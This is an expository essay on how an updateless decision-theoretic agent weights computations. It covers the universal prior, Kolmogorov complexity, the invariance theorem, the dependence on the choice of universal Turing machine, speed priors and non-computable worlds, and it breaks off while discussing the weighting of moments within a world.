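# Measures over computations and the choice of universal Turing machine in updateless decision-making

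## Why an agent that reasons over all computations needs weights

A measure over computations assigns a non-negative weight to every computation a computer could in principle carry out. The weights have a finite sum, and each determines how much its computation counts when an agent compares courses of action. Such measures were first used in the theory of prediction, as a starting point for learning from data. They later became part of updateless decision theory, an approach to rational choice that the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Such an agent can choose one plan for all possible computations, and it keeps its initial weights whatever it later observes. The usual method gives more weight to computations with shorter programs, but program length depends on the machine that runs the program, and the method doesn't specify which machine to use.

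### Programs, machines and universes

A program is a finite list of instructions, which can always be written as a string of zeros and ones. A computation is what happens when a machine carries out the program step by step, whether or not it ever stops. The standard mathematical model of such a machine is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a finite table of rules and reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Most Turing machines do a single job, but a universal Turing machine can imitate every other one. If its tape holds a suitable prefix followed by the other machine's input, it produces the same output as that machine. There are infinitely many universal Turing machines, and they can all run the same computations. The length of the program for a given computation depends on the machine, much as a task that takes one line in one programming language may take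 fifty in another.

A universe with exact laws and a definite starting state can be a computation, and Dai's framework treats it as one. The agent is an algorithm, S, which takes an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and returns a decision. The universe is a larger program that calls S as a subroutine. What S returns on input X changes how every program that calls S with that input continues. The decision therefore affects many universes, because those that differ only in a remote galaxy, or in what happens tomorrow, give the agent the same input today.

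Suppose that every computation runs somewhere. This resembles the physicist Max Tegmark's "Level IV multiverse", in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Dai recommended Tegmark's version as the default setting for a general decision theory, arguing that nobody can rule it out. He added that people may have preferences about mathematical structures directly, in which case it does not matter whether those structures exist physically. The same arithmetic applies to someone who believes in a single real universe but does not know which program it corresponds to, because they still have infinitely many hypotheses to consider.

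### Why counting fails

An agent must decide whether to take a medicine that cures most patients and harms a few. If every computation runs somewhere, infinitely many copies of the agent take the medicine and recover, and infinitely many others take it and get worse. Subtracting one infinity from the other gives no answer. Even though cures outnumber harms in any single hospital, the cured and harmed copies across all computations can be paired one to one with none left over. The same problem arises for refusing the medicine and for almost any other action.

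Adding up the effects one at a time also fails, because the result can depend on the order of the computations, and nothing in the computations determines that order. Suppose an action produces a gain of one unit in each odd-numbered computation and a loss of one unit in each even-numbered one. In numerical order, the running total alternates between 1 and 0. If the list instead takes two odd numbers for every even one, the total grows without limit, and if it takes two even numbers for every odd one, the total falls without limit.

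Weights remove the difficulty. If computation 1 has a weight of 1/2, computation 2 has 1/4, computation 3 has 1/8, and so on, the weights total 1. The action is then worth 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/8 − 1/16 and so on, which comes to 1/3 in whatever order the terms are added. Any weights with a finite total give a finite answer as long as there is some limit to how good or bad a single computation can be. Without such a limit, the difficulty can return. If the stakes double each time the weight halves, all the terms are the same size and the sum does not converge.

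The agent cannot stay neutral by giving every computation the same weight. If the weights are equal and positive, their total is infinite, and if they are all zero, no computation counts. Some computations must therefore count for more than others, and the choice of which ones can determine what the agent should do. Swapping the weights within each neighbouring pair gives computation 2 a weight of 1/2 and computation 1 a weight of 1/4, computation 4 a weight of 1/8 and computation 3 a weight of 1/16, and so on. The total is still 1, and no weight has changed by more than a factor of two, but the action is now worth −1/3, so the agent should avoid it.

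### Policies and the updateless rule

So far the agent has been choosing a single action. In the developed form of Dai's theory, it chooses a policy instead. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) defines a policy as a map from observations to actions, so a policy gives an action for every observation the agent might make. An agent with two possible observations and two possible actions has four policies to choose from, and one with ten observations and two actions has 1,024.

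An updateless agent picks the policy that is best by its initial weights, and it does not discard the worlds that its observations rule out. Its rule is

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{p} w(p)\, U(p,\pi)$$

Here p ranges over all programs, w(p) is the weight of program p, and U(p, π) is the utility of what happens in p when the agent follows policy π. The agent computes this sum for each policy and adopts the one with the largest sum. Programs that the agent's behaviour cannot affect add the same amount to every sum, so they don't change which policy the agent adopts.

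The formula multiplies weights by utilities and adds the results, which works if, as Dai explicitly assumed, the value of what happens in one program does not depend on what happens in another. A person who wants a great symphony to exist in at least one universe, and is indifferent to a second performance elsewhere, has preferences that violate this assumption. For such cases, Dai's general version assigns a utility to the combined histories of all the programs. Because no agent can foresee how every program will run, it also gives the agent a "mathematical intuition" that assigns probabilities to the possible histories. Dai left open the problem of how this intuition would work.

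*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formally states both versions of the theory. In the original version, the algorithm waits for an input and then looks for the best output to that input. In the revised version, it compares maps from inputs to outputs before any input arrives, then looks up the output that the best map prescribes for the input it receives. The rule above corresponds to the revised version.

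*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the updateless rule with a card game. Alice receives a card that is high or low with equal chances, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she has. Bob does best by stating his true belief, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks. Alice has four policies. If she never shows the card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Under the other three (always show, show only a low card, show only a high card), Bob learns which card she has, so she loses nothing when it is low and a dollar when it is high, or 50 cents on average. Alice therefore keeps the card hidden under the updateless rule, even when it is low.

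An agent that conditions on what it sees instead rules out every world in which it would have seen something else, rescales the remaining weights, and takes the action that does best in the worlds that are left. If Alice reasons this way, she shows a low card, since doing so loses her nothing. But Bob can predict this, so he knows her card is high when she doesn't show it. The two kinds of agent act differently here because what Alice does with one card affects what Bob believes when she holds the other. Without a link of that sort they usually act the same way, and Soares and Fallenstein observe that conditioning is often the best policy. In an example from Dai, balls are drawn from an urn containing five red and five white, and before each draw the agent states the probability of red and receives a logarithmic score for accuracy. The policy with the best average score is to state the share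 of red balls among those remaining, as ordinary conditioning would. An updateless agent thus responds to evidence through its policy, without changing the weights it used to evaluate that policy. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) adds that the agent must both select a whole policy and evaluate it without updating, because an agent that selects a policy but evaluates it in the light of its current observation will hardly ever act differently from one that selects a single action.

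### An even bet across two universes

Eight years before he published the theory, Dai (2001) illustrated the role of the weights with a simple example. In *relevance of the real measure*, he asked the members of a mailing list to imagine that only two universes are logically possible, A with measure 0.9 and B with measure 0.1. Their histories are identical until an experiment takes place in both, with outcome "a" in A and "b" in B. Before the experiment, someone offers a bet of $10 at even odds that the outcome will be "a". Anyone who accepts wins $10 in A and loses $10 in B.

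With utility counted in dollars, the bet is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10, or $8, so the agent should take it. If the two measures are exchanged, the bet is worth −$8 and the agent should decline. The choice depends on the weights, because the facts about the universes and the payoffs are the same in both cases.

Dai asked why the measures of the two universes should affect the agent's decision. The agent in his example knows that there are two universes and what will happen in each, so it lacks no relevant information. A person who cared only about universe B would turn down the bet, and Dai saw nothing irrational in that, even if A had measure 1 and B had measure 0. He argued that a measure affects decisions only if it enters the utility function, and it was not clear to him that it must.

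Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that in the theory that all universes exist, the chance that a person will experience a given outcome is proportional to its measure. Someone who bets on B will therefore probably experience losing. "You can't just choose whatever reality you like," he wrote. Dai answered that utility should concern the world and not just one's own experiences, since people reasonably care about things they will never see, such as what happens to their estates after they die. He added that in ordinary gambling, within a single universe, people who always back the unlikely outcome go broke and evolution eliminates them, whereas in the two-universe case they prosper in B, the universe they care about, just as their opponents prosper in A.

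Finney tried to explain the number in terms of copies. If somebody simulates one world nine times as often as another, its inhabitants might plausibly be nine times as likely to experience it. Dai replied that the extra runs change nothing for the people inside, and that it was still unclear why anyone should care nine times as much. Finney himself thought the appeal to copies required assumptions as arbitrary as the ones it was meant to replace. His stronger point is that a theory in which everything happens predicts nothing unless some measure connects it to what observers should expect. That shows why such a theory needs a measure, but it doesn't answer Dai's question of whether an agent must use that measure to make decisions.

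Part of the disagreement is about what a weight is. Dai returned to this question in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), where he considered readings that fall into three groups. A weight may be a probability, the degree to which the agent believes that a computation is the real one, or the one it is in. It may be a degree of reality, so that all computations exist but some exist more than others. Or it may be how much the agent cares about what happens in that computation, in which case the weights together form a caring measure. The sum in the updateless rule is the same on every reading, but the readings differ on whether the weights can be mistaken, because a belief can be badly founded and it is hard to imagine how a bare preference between worlds could be.

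Dai, who leaned towards the care reading, thought that all these readings suffered from arbitrariness. Initial weights come before any observation, so they ought to express complete ignorance, yet any particular set of weights carries information. The usual set is the universal prior, which gives more weight to computations with shorter programs. Measuring program length requires choosing a particular universal Turing machine, called the reference machine, and Dai asked where the information about which machine to use came from. David Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* illustrates the problem with a contrived universal machine that has Bigfoot built into its programming language, so that a very short program can describe the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room. A friend who puts the chance of Bigfoot next door at 50 per cent could cite that machine to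 defend his estimate. He might also refuse to enter the room, and an updateless agent with his weights would plan its whole policy around them. If the weights depend on an arbitrary machine, the agent's choices may depend on it too.

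## How the reference machine sets the weights

The universal machine with Bigfoot built into its language gives a world containing Bigfoot a large weight because the usual weights depend only on program length. On an ordinary machine, a program for the same world has to describe Bigfoot in full, and every extra bit halves the world's weight. Two definitions make this exact, one for the length of the shortest program and one for converting lengths into weights.

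### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x on a universal machine U is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p. The first billion digits of π have low complexity, because a few lines of code can compute them. Most strings of a billion bits have a complexity of about a billion, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. No algorithm can compute K_U for every object. Someone who runs more programs for longer can find shorter descriptions of x, but will never know whether a program that is still running would have given a shorter one.

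If every string of length n counted as a program with weight 2⁻ⁿ, the 2ⁿ programs of each length would have a total weight of 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. To keep the total finite, *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) admits only self-delimiting programs, which means that no program is the beginning of another. A random sequence of bits then begins with at most one program, and the probability that it begins with a given program of length n is 2⁻ⁿ, which is that program's weight. Because these events are mutually exclusive, their probabilities add up to at most 1, and so do the weights.

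### The universal prior

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned lengths into weights by imagining a universal machine whose program comes from coin tosses. The modern version uses a monotone machine, which reads its input and writes its output from left to right and can never erase what it has written. Its output can go on for ever, like the history of a world. The universal prior of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x:

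$$M_U(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The asterisk stands for whatever output follows x. The sum runs over the minimal programs for x, those that would no longer produce x without their last bit. A 10-bit program adds 1/1,024 to the sum, and an 11-bit program adds half as much. In the updateless rule, w(p) becomes 2^(−ℓ(p)), and a world that several programs generate gets the sum of their weights. The shortest program usually contributes much of that sum, so 2^(−K_U) is a convenient estimate of a world's weight.

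M_U is a semimeasure, a probability-like assignment whose total may fall below one. For example, one machine reads a single bit, then prints zeros forever if the bit is 0, or a single 1 and nothing more if it is 1. Its output begins with 1 half of the time but never with 10 or 11, so half of the probability is lost after the first symbol. Every universal machine can imitate this one and therefore loses some probability in the same way. This loss is not a problem for the updateless rule, which requires only a finite total.

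Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, regards semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity. No computable method can learn every computable pattern, because the method itself can be used to compute a sequence in which each symbol is the one the method gives the lower probability, and it would never learn that sequence. Semimeasures avoid this problem because they only have to be computable from below, by a series of approximations that rise towards the true value without showing how close they are.

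The universal prior also has a second form, as a weighted average of hypotheses. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, start from a list T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on of all monotone machines, and a code that assigns a self-delimiting codeword I(i) to each. When U reads I(i) followed by p, it does what Tᵢ would do with p. Every program that produces output on U splits into a codeword and a remainder in exactly one way, and the two lengths add up, so the sum above becomes

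$$M_U(x) = \sum_{i} 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\, \lambda_{T_i}(x)$$

where λ with subscript Tᵢ is the probability that machine Tᵢ, fed with coin tosses, produces an output beginning with x. The first few tosses select a machine, and the rest supply its input. Each machine on the list acts as a hypothesis about how the world's history comes about, and its weight depends on the length of its codeword.

As Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, the Kolmogorov complexity of a machine T on U is the length of the shortest prefix with which U can imitate T. The textbook mixture therefore weights each hypothesis by 2^(−K_U), and it agrees with M_U to within a constant factor. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states that M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ρ)) ρ(x) for every semimeasure ρ that is computable from below. The guarantees for prediction depend on this inequality.

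### The invariance theorem

Suppose that U and V are both universal. Let q be the prefix with which U imitates V, in other words an interpreter for V written in the language of U. For every program p, U does with qp what V does with p alone. Now let p be the shortest program for x on V. Then qp is a program for x on U, with length ℓ(q) + K_V(x). The shortest program for x on U may be shorter than that but cannot be longer, so

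$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + \ell(q)$$

V has an interpreter r for U, and the same argument gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + ℓ(r). The two complexities of x therefore differ by no more than the length of the longer interpreter. Neither interpreter depends on x, so the same bound holds for every object. This is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff and Andrei Kolmogorov proved independently. The translation constant, c, is the largest difference that occurs for any object.

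The proof assumes that U can detect where the interpreter ends and the program begins. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* adds an extra bit after each bit of the interpreter, a 0 if more of the interpreter follows and a 1 if it is complete. An n-bit interpreter therefore takes up 2n bits of U's input.

Adding c bits to a program's length divides its weight by 2^c. When an agent compares worlds A and B, the odds of A against B on U are 2^(K_U(B) − K_U(A)) to 1. If the translation constant between U and another machine is c bits, the program for A may be c bits longer on the other machine and the program for B c bits shorter, so the odds can change by a factor of up to 2^(2c). If c is 10, that factor is about a million.

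### Reversing the odds between two worlds

Suppose that on U the shortest program for world A has 50 bits and the shortest program for world B has 60. The odds favour A by 2^10, or 1,024, to 1. Another machine, V, outputs B if its program is 0, and runs U on the remaining bits if its program starts with 1.

V is universal because it can imitate any machine when given a 1 followed by the prefix that U would need. On V, however, A takes 51 bits to specify and B takes 1. The odds are now 2^50 to 1 in favour of B, or about a million billion to 1.

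The odds have changed by a factor of 2^60, because the program for B is 59 bits shorter on V and every other program is one bit longer. The translation constant is therefore 59, and the theorem would have allowed a change of up to 2^118. B now has at least half of the total weight, since a coin toss produces the program 0 half of the time. Any two worlds other than B keep the odds they had on U, because V adds one bit to the programs for both. Someone could therefore promote B without changing the odds between other worlds, and the same method works for any finite list of favoured worlds.

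### Which comes first, the machine or the object

The example is consistent with the invariance theorem because the theorem applies to two machines that someone has already chosen. Sterkenburg explains that if the machines are fixed and the sequences get longer, the translation constant c stays the same, so its effect on the complexity per symbol shrinks towards zero. If c is 1,000 bits, for example, the two machines' complexities for a sequence of a million symbols differ by at most 0.001 bits per symbol. But if the machines are chosen after the sequence, Sterkenburg writes, the difference in complexity can be "literally anything".

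Each pair of universal machines has a finite translation constant, but no single number is large enough for all pairs. The construction of V would give B a one-bit program even if B's shortest program on U were a billion bits long. In the other direction, a machine that accepts only programs beginning with a thousand zeros, and then runs U on the rest, makes every program a thousand bits longer, and a longer prefix would add more. A single bound exists only if the machines are restricted, for instance to a finite list, where some pair has the largest constant.

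This matters for an updateless agent because it compares whole worlds. A world's program does not get longer as the world runs, so c does not become negligible relative to the program's length, as it would relative to a growing sequence of data. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) makes the similar point that, for finite strings, c can be arbitrarily large in practice and greatly affects the complexity of short ones.

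### How long real interpreters are

*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's view that "reasonable" choices of machine would give estimates that agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Programmers have since written interpreters short enough to quantify the difference between machines.

John Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* describes a language he invented in 2004 to give Kolmogorov complexity a simple and concrete definition. The language is based on the lambda calculus, a notation from logic in which a program can only define functions and apply one function to another. The bits 00 introduce a definition, 01 introduces an application, and a variable is a run of ones followed by a zero. The universal machine takes 232 bits, a program that copies its input takes 4, and one that marks which whole numbers are prime takes 167.

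Tromp also wrote an interpreter for Brainfuck, a programming language with only eight instructions. The interpreter is 829 bits long in a version of his language that reads and writes whole bytes, so an object's shortest program in that version is at most about 829 bits longer than its shortest program in Brainfuck. He left writing an interpreter for his language in Brainfuck as an exercise, so the limit is known in only one direction.

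Combinatory logic builds every program out of two basic functions. An interpreter for it takes 130 bits in binary lambda calculus, and an interpreter for binary lambda calculus takes 617 bits in combinatory logic. Shorter interpreters may exist, so these lengths are upper limits. They add up to 747 bits, so switching between the two languages changes the odds between two worlds by a factor of at most 2^747, a number with 225 digits.

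That factor is huge, but it corresponds to a difference in program length of only 747 bits, which is less than 100 bytes, or about one sentence of text. If the program for A is more than 747 bits shorter than the program for B in one of these languages, A also gets more weight in the other. A world that takes a page of code therefore gets more weight in both languages than one that takes a book. The ranking may change between languages when programs differ by a few dozen bits, which is enough to make one world count billions of times as much as another. The figures also cover only languages designed to be small, and whether a short interpreter is a sign that a machine is natural is a separate question.

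### A choice of machine is a choice of weights

The mixture formula takes a universal machine and gives a weight to every hypothesis. Wood and colleagues proved that one can also choose the weights first and build a universal machine whose prior is exactly the mixture with those weights. The weights can be any positive numbers that add up to at most 1, provided that a program can approximate them from below.

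The new universal machine reads a codeword and then runs the machine that the codeword stands for. A hypothesis's weight is the probability that coin tosses produce one of the codewords for its machine. To give a hypothesis a weight of 3/8, for example, the construction splits 3/8 into 1/4 + 1/8 and gives the corresponding machine two codewords, one of two bits and one of three. Other weights may need infinitely many codewords. As long as the weights total no more than 1, a standard theorem of coding theory ensures that suitable codewords exist, with none the beginning of another.

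Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, noticed a gap in this proof. Different machines can generate the same hypothesis, so a list that covers every hypothesis may still leave out some machines, and the result might not be universal. He closed the gap by including in the list a machine already known to be universal. He also showed that the weights can always be computable and sum to exactly 1. Choosing a reference machine is therefore equivalent to choosing computable weights for all the hypotheses. An agent that adopts "the universal prior" without specifying a machine has committed only to giving every hypothesis some positive weight by a computable rule. Young proved that a weighted mixture of universal priors is itself the universal prior of some machine, so averaging over several machines still amounts to choosing one.

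These results depend on a strict definition of "universal", under which a machine can imitate every other machine when given a suitable prefix. Young distinguishes this from two weaker properties. A machine is surjective if it can produce every output, and optimal if its prior never falls below another machine's by more than a constant factor. A machine that copies its input is surjective but not optimal, because it gives a run of n zeros a probability of only 2⁻ⁿ, while a machine that prints nothing but zeros gives it a probability of 1, and no constant factor covers that gap for every n. Wood and colleagues had already shown that some optimal priors do not come from any strictly universal machine. One such prior comes from a machine that always begins by printing a 0 or a 1, and so cannot imitate a machine that prints nothing. Requiring only optimality therefore leaves even more priors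 to choose from.

### What remains of simplicity

Solomonoff gave two reasons for thinking his prior was a good starting point. It gives all inputs of the same length equal probability, in line with the principle of indifference, which applies when there is no reason to prefer one to another. It also favours short descriptions, in line with Occam's razor, which holds that simpler hypotheses are more likely. Both reasons rely on the machine's input coming from flips of a fair coin.

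Sterkenburg proved that the coin does not have to be fair. Suppose it lands on 1 nine times out of ten. The six-bit codeword 111111 then comes up with probability of about 0.53 and the one-bit codeword 0 with probability 0.1, so the longer codeword has more than five times the weight. The weights still form a universal mixture, and by the earlier theorem that mixture is the fair-coin prior of some other universal machine. The same holds for any computable source of bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, provided that every codeword can come up with positive probability. All such sources yield the same set of priors, so Sterkenburg concludes that the link with short descriptions comes from one way of writing the prior down, which undermines both of Solomonoff's reasons.

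Sterkenburg rejects a related argument by Marcus Hutter that weights of 2^(−K) are the best choice for a mixture, essentially because no other permitted weights exceed them by more than a constant factor. Sterkenburg calls this optimality "meaningless", since every universal mixture can be rewritten with weights that have the same property. The mixture with weights 2^(−K) is one of the hypotheses on the list, and its weight can be distributed among all the hypotheses in proportion to 2^(−K). This changes the individual weights but not the prior.

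Any choice of weights preserves a weak preference for simplicity. If the weights sum to 1, at most a thousand computations can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, so the weights must eventually become small in any list of all computations. But this favours whatever comes early in the list, which depends partly on the reference machine and includes B when that machine is V.

In his 2026 paper, Sterkenburg adds that a hypothesis is simple only relative to a method of description, just as it is probable only relative to a probability distribution. Whether A is simpler than B therefore depends on the language as well as on the two worlds, unless the difference in program length is too large for any acceptable language to reverse. The prior predicts well because it gives every hypothesis a positive weight, and Sterkenburg doubts that Occam's razor adds anything to that explanation.

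## Choices beyond the machine: running time, computability and location

An agent that has chosen a reference machine must still make other choices to determine its weights. The universal prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time. It covers only worlds that a monotone machine can output, and it assigns weight to whole worlds without dividing that weight among the people and moments inside them. An agent could reasonably make each of these choices differently. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine shifts the odds between any two worlds by at most a fixed factor, whereas several of the changes described here can shift them by an arbitrarily large factor.

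### Charging for running time

The universal prior gives two programs of equal length the same weight, even if one prints a world's history at once and the other takes a trillion years. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber asked how someone with large but limited resources would compute every possible universe. He proposed that everything the most efficient method cannot compute within t steps should have a total weight inversely proportional to t.

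His method runs all programs side by side, in phases. In phase i, a program of length ℓ runs for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so in phase 10 a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets 2. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before and receives half the weight. The result is the speed prior, to which he later devoted a separate paper, *The Speed Prior* (2002):

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

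The inner sum runs over the programs that produce x in phase i. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that, to within a constant factor, this is the same as

$$\sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Length counts twice because coin tosses are less likely to produce a longer program, and because a longer program gets fewer steps in each phase. Filan and colleagues proposed a variant in which length counts only once:

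$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Here, doubling the running time costs a program as much as one extra bit, and a billion steps cost about 30 bits.

The weights these two formulas assign can differ by an arbitrarily large factor, even on a single machine. If the shortest program for a world has k bits, the variant gives that world at least 2^k times as much weight as Schmidhuber's formula, up to a constant factor. An agent that penalises slow programs therefore still has to decide how heavily to penalise long ones.

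No algorithm can compute the universal prior, but an algorithm can approximate either of these formulas to any desired accuracy. The time it needs may grow exponentially with the length of x for Schmidhuber's formula and doubly exponentially for the variant. Filan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can approximate either formula in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the length of x.

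### When a machine squares the running time

A constant slowdown does no harm. A machine that takes 1,024 times as many steps for every program divides every weight by 1,024, as if each program had ten more bits, and the odds between worlds stay the same. But suppose that machine V needs t² steps for a task that takes machine U only t, and that programs have the same length on both. If weights are 2^(−ℓ) divided by running time, the weight on U exceeds the weight on V by a factor of

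$$\frac{2^{-\ell}/t}{2^{-\ell}/t^{2}} = t$$

The factor is a thousand after a thousand steps and a billion after a billion steps, so no constant bounds it.

This can reverse the order of two worlds even when the translation constant is zero. Suppose A's program is 30 bits shorter than B's but takes 2^40 steps on U, while B's takes 2^20. On U, A gains a factor of 2^30 from its length and loses a factor of 2^20 from its running time, so it counts 1,024 times as much as B. On V, the running times are 2^80 and 2^40, so A loses a factor of 2^40 and B counts 1,024 times as much as A.

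Running time also affects how quickly the weight of future moments falls. Schmidhuber calculated that, under the speed prior, the probability that our universe will last 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most 2^(−n). He noted that this assumes computing a history takes time proportional to its length. If the first n moments take n² steps instead, a history twice as long gets a quarter of the weight rather than half. This difference can determine whether the agent's sums are finite. If an agent values every moment equally and weights the nth moment by 1/n, its sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which grows without limit. With weights of 1/n², the sum converges to about 1.64.

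Schmidhuber wrote that if our universe comes from the speed prior on some machine, estimating the weights on a different machine makes no essential difference. That is true if each machine can imitate the other with a slowdown of at most a constant factor, but not if one of them squares the running time. Universality alone does not limit the slowdown, because a machine that imitates U but idles for 2^t steps before the t-th step can still run every program. Filan and colleagues assume that their universal machine has at most a polynomial overhead, so that t steps become no more than some fixed power of t. That is enough for prediction, because their error bounds depend on the logarithm of the running time, and the logarithm of t² is only twice the logarithm of t. But an agent comparing worlds multiplies by the weights themselves, so a polynomial overhead can change its comparisons substantially.

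### Where the slowdown is unavoidable

Some slowdowns only reflect the best known simulation, while others are provably unavoidable. The clearest proofs concern machines with a single tape. To copy a string of n bits onto the blank tape beside it, the head must carry the bits a distance of about n, and it can hold only a fixed amount of information at a time. *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) uses this argument to show that copying takes on the order of n² steps. A machine with a second tape can do it in a few times n steps. Checking whether a string is a palindrome also takes on the order of n² steps on one tape, and *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) describes that result as one of the first lower bounds on computing time.

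Monotone machines keep their one-way input on a separate tape. For machines with such an input tape, Maass (1985) proved in *Combinatorial lower bound arguments for deterministic and nondeterministic Turing machines* that some tasks take on the order of t² steps with one work tape but only t with two. This is the largest gap possible, because one tape can always simulate several in about t² steps. Having one work tape instead of two can therefore square the running time on machines much like those that define the universal prior. The known result is weaker for machines that can also move back and forth along their input. Maass, Schnitger and colleagues (1993) proved in *Two Tapes Versus One for Off-Line Turing Machines* that one work tape is slower than two by more than a constant factor, but not that the running time must be squared.

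Other differences between machines affect running time much less. A machine with two work tapes can imitate t steps of a machine with any larger number of tapes in about t log t steps. The slowdown factor still grows without limit, but it is only about 30 after a billion steps. For some differences, the slowdown is at most a constant factor. Jiang, Seiferas and Vitányi proved in *Two heads are better than two tapes* that two ordinary tapes cannot always keep pace, symbol by symbol, with one tape that has two heads. But they note that two tapes can do the same work in a total time proportional to t, and that four tapes can do it with no slowdown.

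For machines that resemble everyday computers, the usual results are upper limits on the slowdown. A random-access machine can go straight to any memory location without moving a head along a tape. According to *Fine-Grained I/O Complexity via Reductions* (2017), a Turing machine can simulate it with a quadratic slowdown. Apart from a factor that depends on the size of the memory cells, t steps become at most t^1.5 on a two-dimensional tape and t^(4/3) on a three-dimensional one. *A Formalization and Proof of the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (2012) shows that a single-tape machine can run any effective sequential algorithm in at most about the fifth power of its original time. The paper leaves open whether a smaller power would do, so its result doesn't establish that any world actually loses that much weight.

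The lower bounds also describe only the hardest tasks, and a given world may be easier to compute. Much depends on how well the world's layout fits the machine's memory. Neighbouring points in a three-dimensional space can be far apart on a one-dimensional tape, so a machine with three-dimensional memory may give such a world more weight than a one-tape machine does.

### Worlds that no ordinary program can print

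The type of machine also determines which worlds get any weight. If only halting programs count, a world whose history never ends gets none, because a halting program prints only finitely many symbols. Monotone machines avoid that restriction. Schmidhuber also studied general Turing machines, which, unlike monotone ones, can edit their earlier output. A general machine computes a history if every symbol eventually stops changing, even if an observer can't tell when a symbol has reached its final value.

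He gave the example of a universe with simple laws plus what looks like random noise. The nth bit of noise is 1 if the nth program on a list of all programs halts, and 0 if it runs for ever. A general machine can start with all zeros, run all the programs in turn, and change a 0 to a 1 whenever a program halts, so every bit is eventually right. A monotone machine can't change a bit after writing it, and no program for it can get every bit right, since that would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. Coin tosses could supply the correct bits for a while, but the probability that they do so for ever is zero, so the whole history has zero weight on every monotone machine.

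Finite parts of such histories have positive weight, but the gap between types of machine has no upper limit. One example is the probability, written in binary, that a machine fed with coin tosses will halt. The shortest program for its first n digits has about n bits on a monotone machine. Schmidhuber showed that this length grows only with the logarithm of n on a machine that may edit its output, provided each edit moves the output later in alphabetical order. For a million digits, the difference is close to a million bits, apart from a constant that does not depend on n. He also found strings that are as hard to compress on these editing machines as the halting probability is on monotone ones, but that have short programs on general machines.

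Adopting the most permissive type of machine does not avoid the choice. Schmidhuber proved that no algorithm can work out which programs on a general machine eventually settle on an output, even if the algorithm may revise its answer finitely many times, so nobody can calculate the corresponding weights, even in the limit. His paper also includes a proof by Marcus Hutter that there is no universal prior at that level, because among all the weightings that an algorithm can approximate in the limit, none matches every other to within a constant factor.

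Mathematics also contains worlds that only an oracle machine could compute. An oracle machine is a Turing machine with an added device that answers questions no algorithm can, such as whether any given program halts. An invariance theorem holds among machines with the same oracle, but for every oracle there is a stronger one that can decide questions about those machines that they cannot decide themselves. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, argued that an agent not certain that such worlds are impossible has to take them into account, and so needs a measure that gives them some weight.

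Dai proposed a "set theoretic universal measure", which gives a mathematical structure more weight the shorter its description in a formal set theory. This covers far more of mathematics than a measure over programs does. But someone still has to choose the set theory, as they had to choose the machine, and the measure still leaves things out. Dai's example is a device that can decide whether any statement of set theory is true, which set theory cannot describe as a set. He concluded more broadly that no single measure is objectively correct.

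### Why a constant cannot repair a zero

For two machines of the same type, the invariance theorem guarantees that a world's weight on one is at least 2^(−c) times its weight on the other, for some constant c. No value of c satisfies this bound if a world has a weight of 1/1,000 under one weighting and zero under another. Conditioning on evidence cannot make the zero weight positive, because it only rescales the weights. In the updateless rule, a world with zero weight adds nothing to the sum, so saving a billion lives there would not raise a policy's score.

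An agent whose weights cover only computable worlds might find a box that has correctly said whether each of a million programs halts. Some computable worlds contain a box with those million answers stored inside, and the agent has to choose its response entirely by what would happen in worlds like these. If the box gives another million correct answers, the agent turns to computable worlds where the box stores two million. Dai feared that people would build the universal prior into an AI, which would then be unable to accept that anything non-computable exists, whatever it observed.

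Bruno Marchal, another member of the mailing list, found this mysterious and replied that even Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is enough to prove that non-computable things must exist. But an agent's choices depend on the weights it gives to worlds, and it can prove that a non-computable function exists while giving no weight to worlds in which a box computes that function.

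### Weighting moments within a world

Weights on whole worlds give finite sums only if the stakes in a single world are limited, and they are not limited if populations can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that for every n, some program of n bits generates a world with 4^n inhabitants. That world has a weight of about 2^(−n), so its inhabitants together count for about 2^n, and the sum over all n is infinite.

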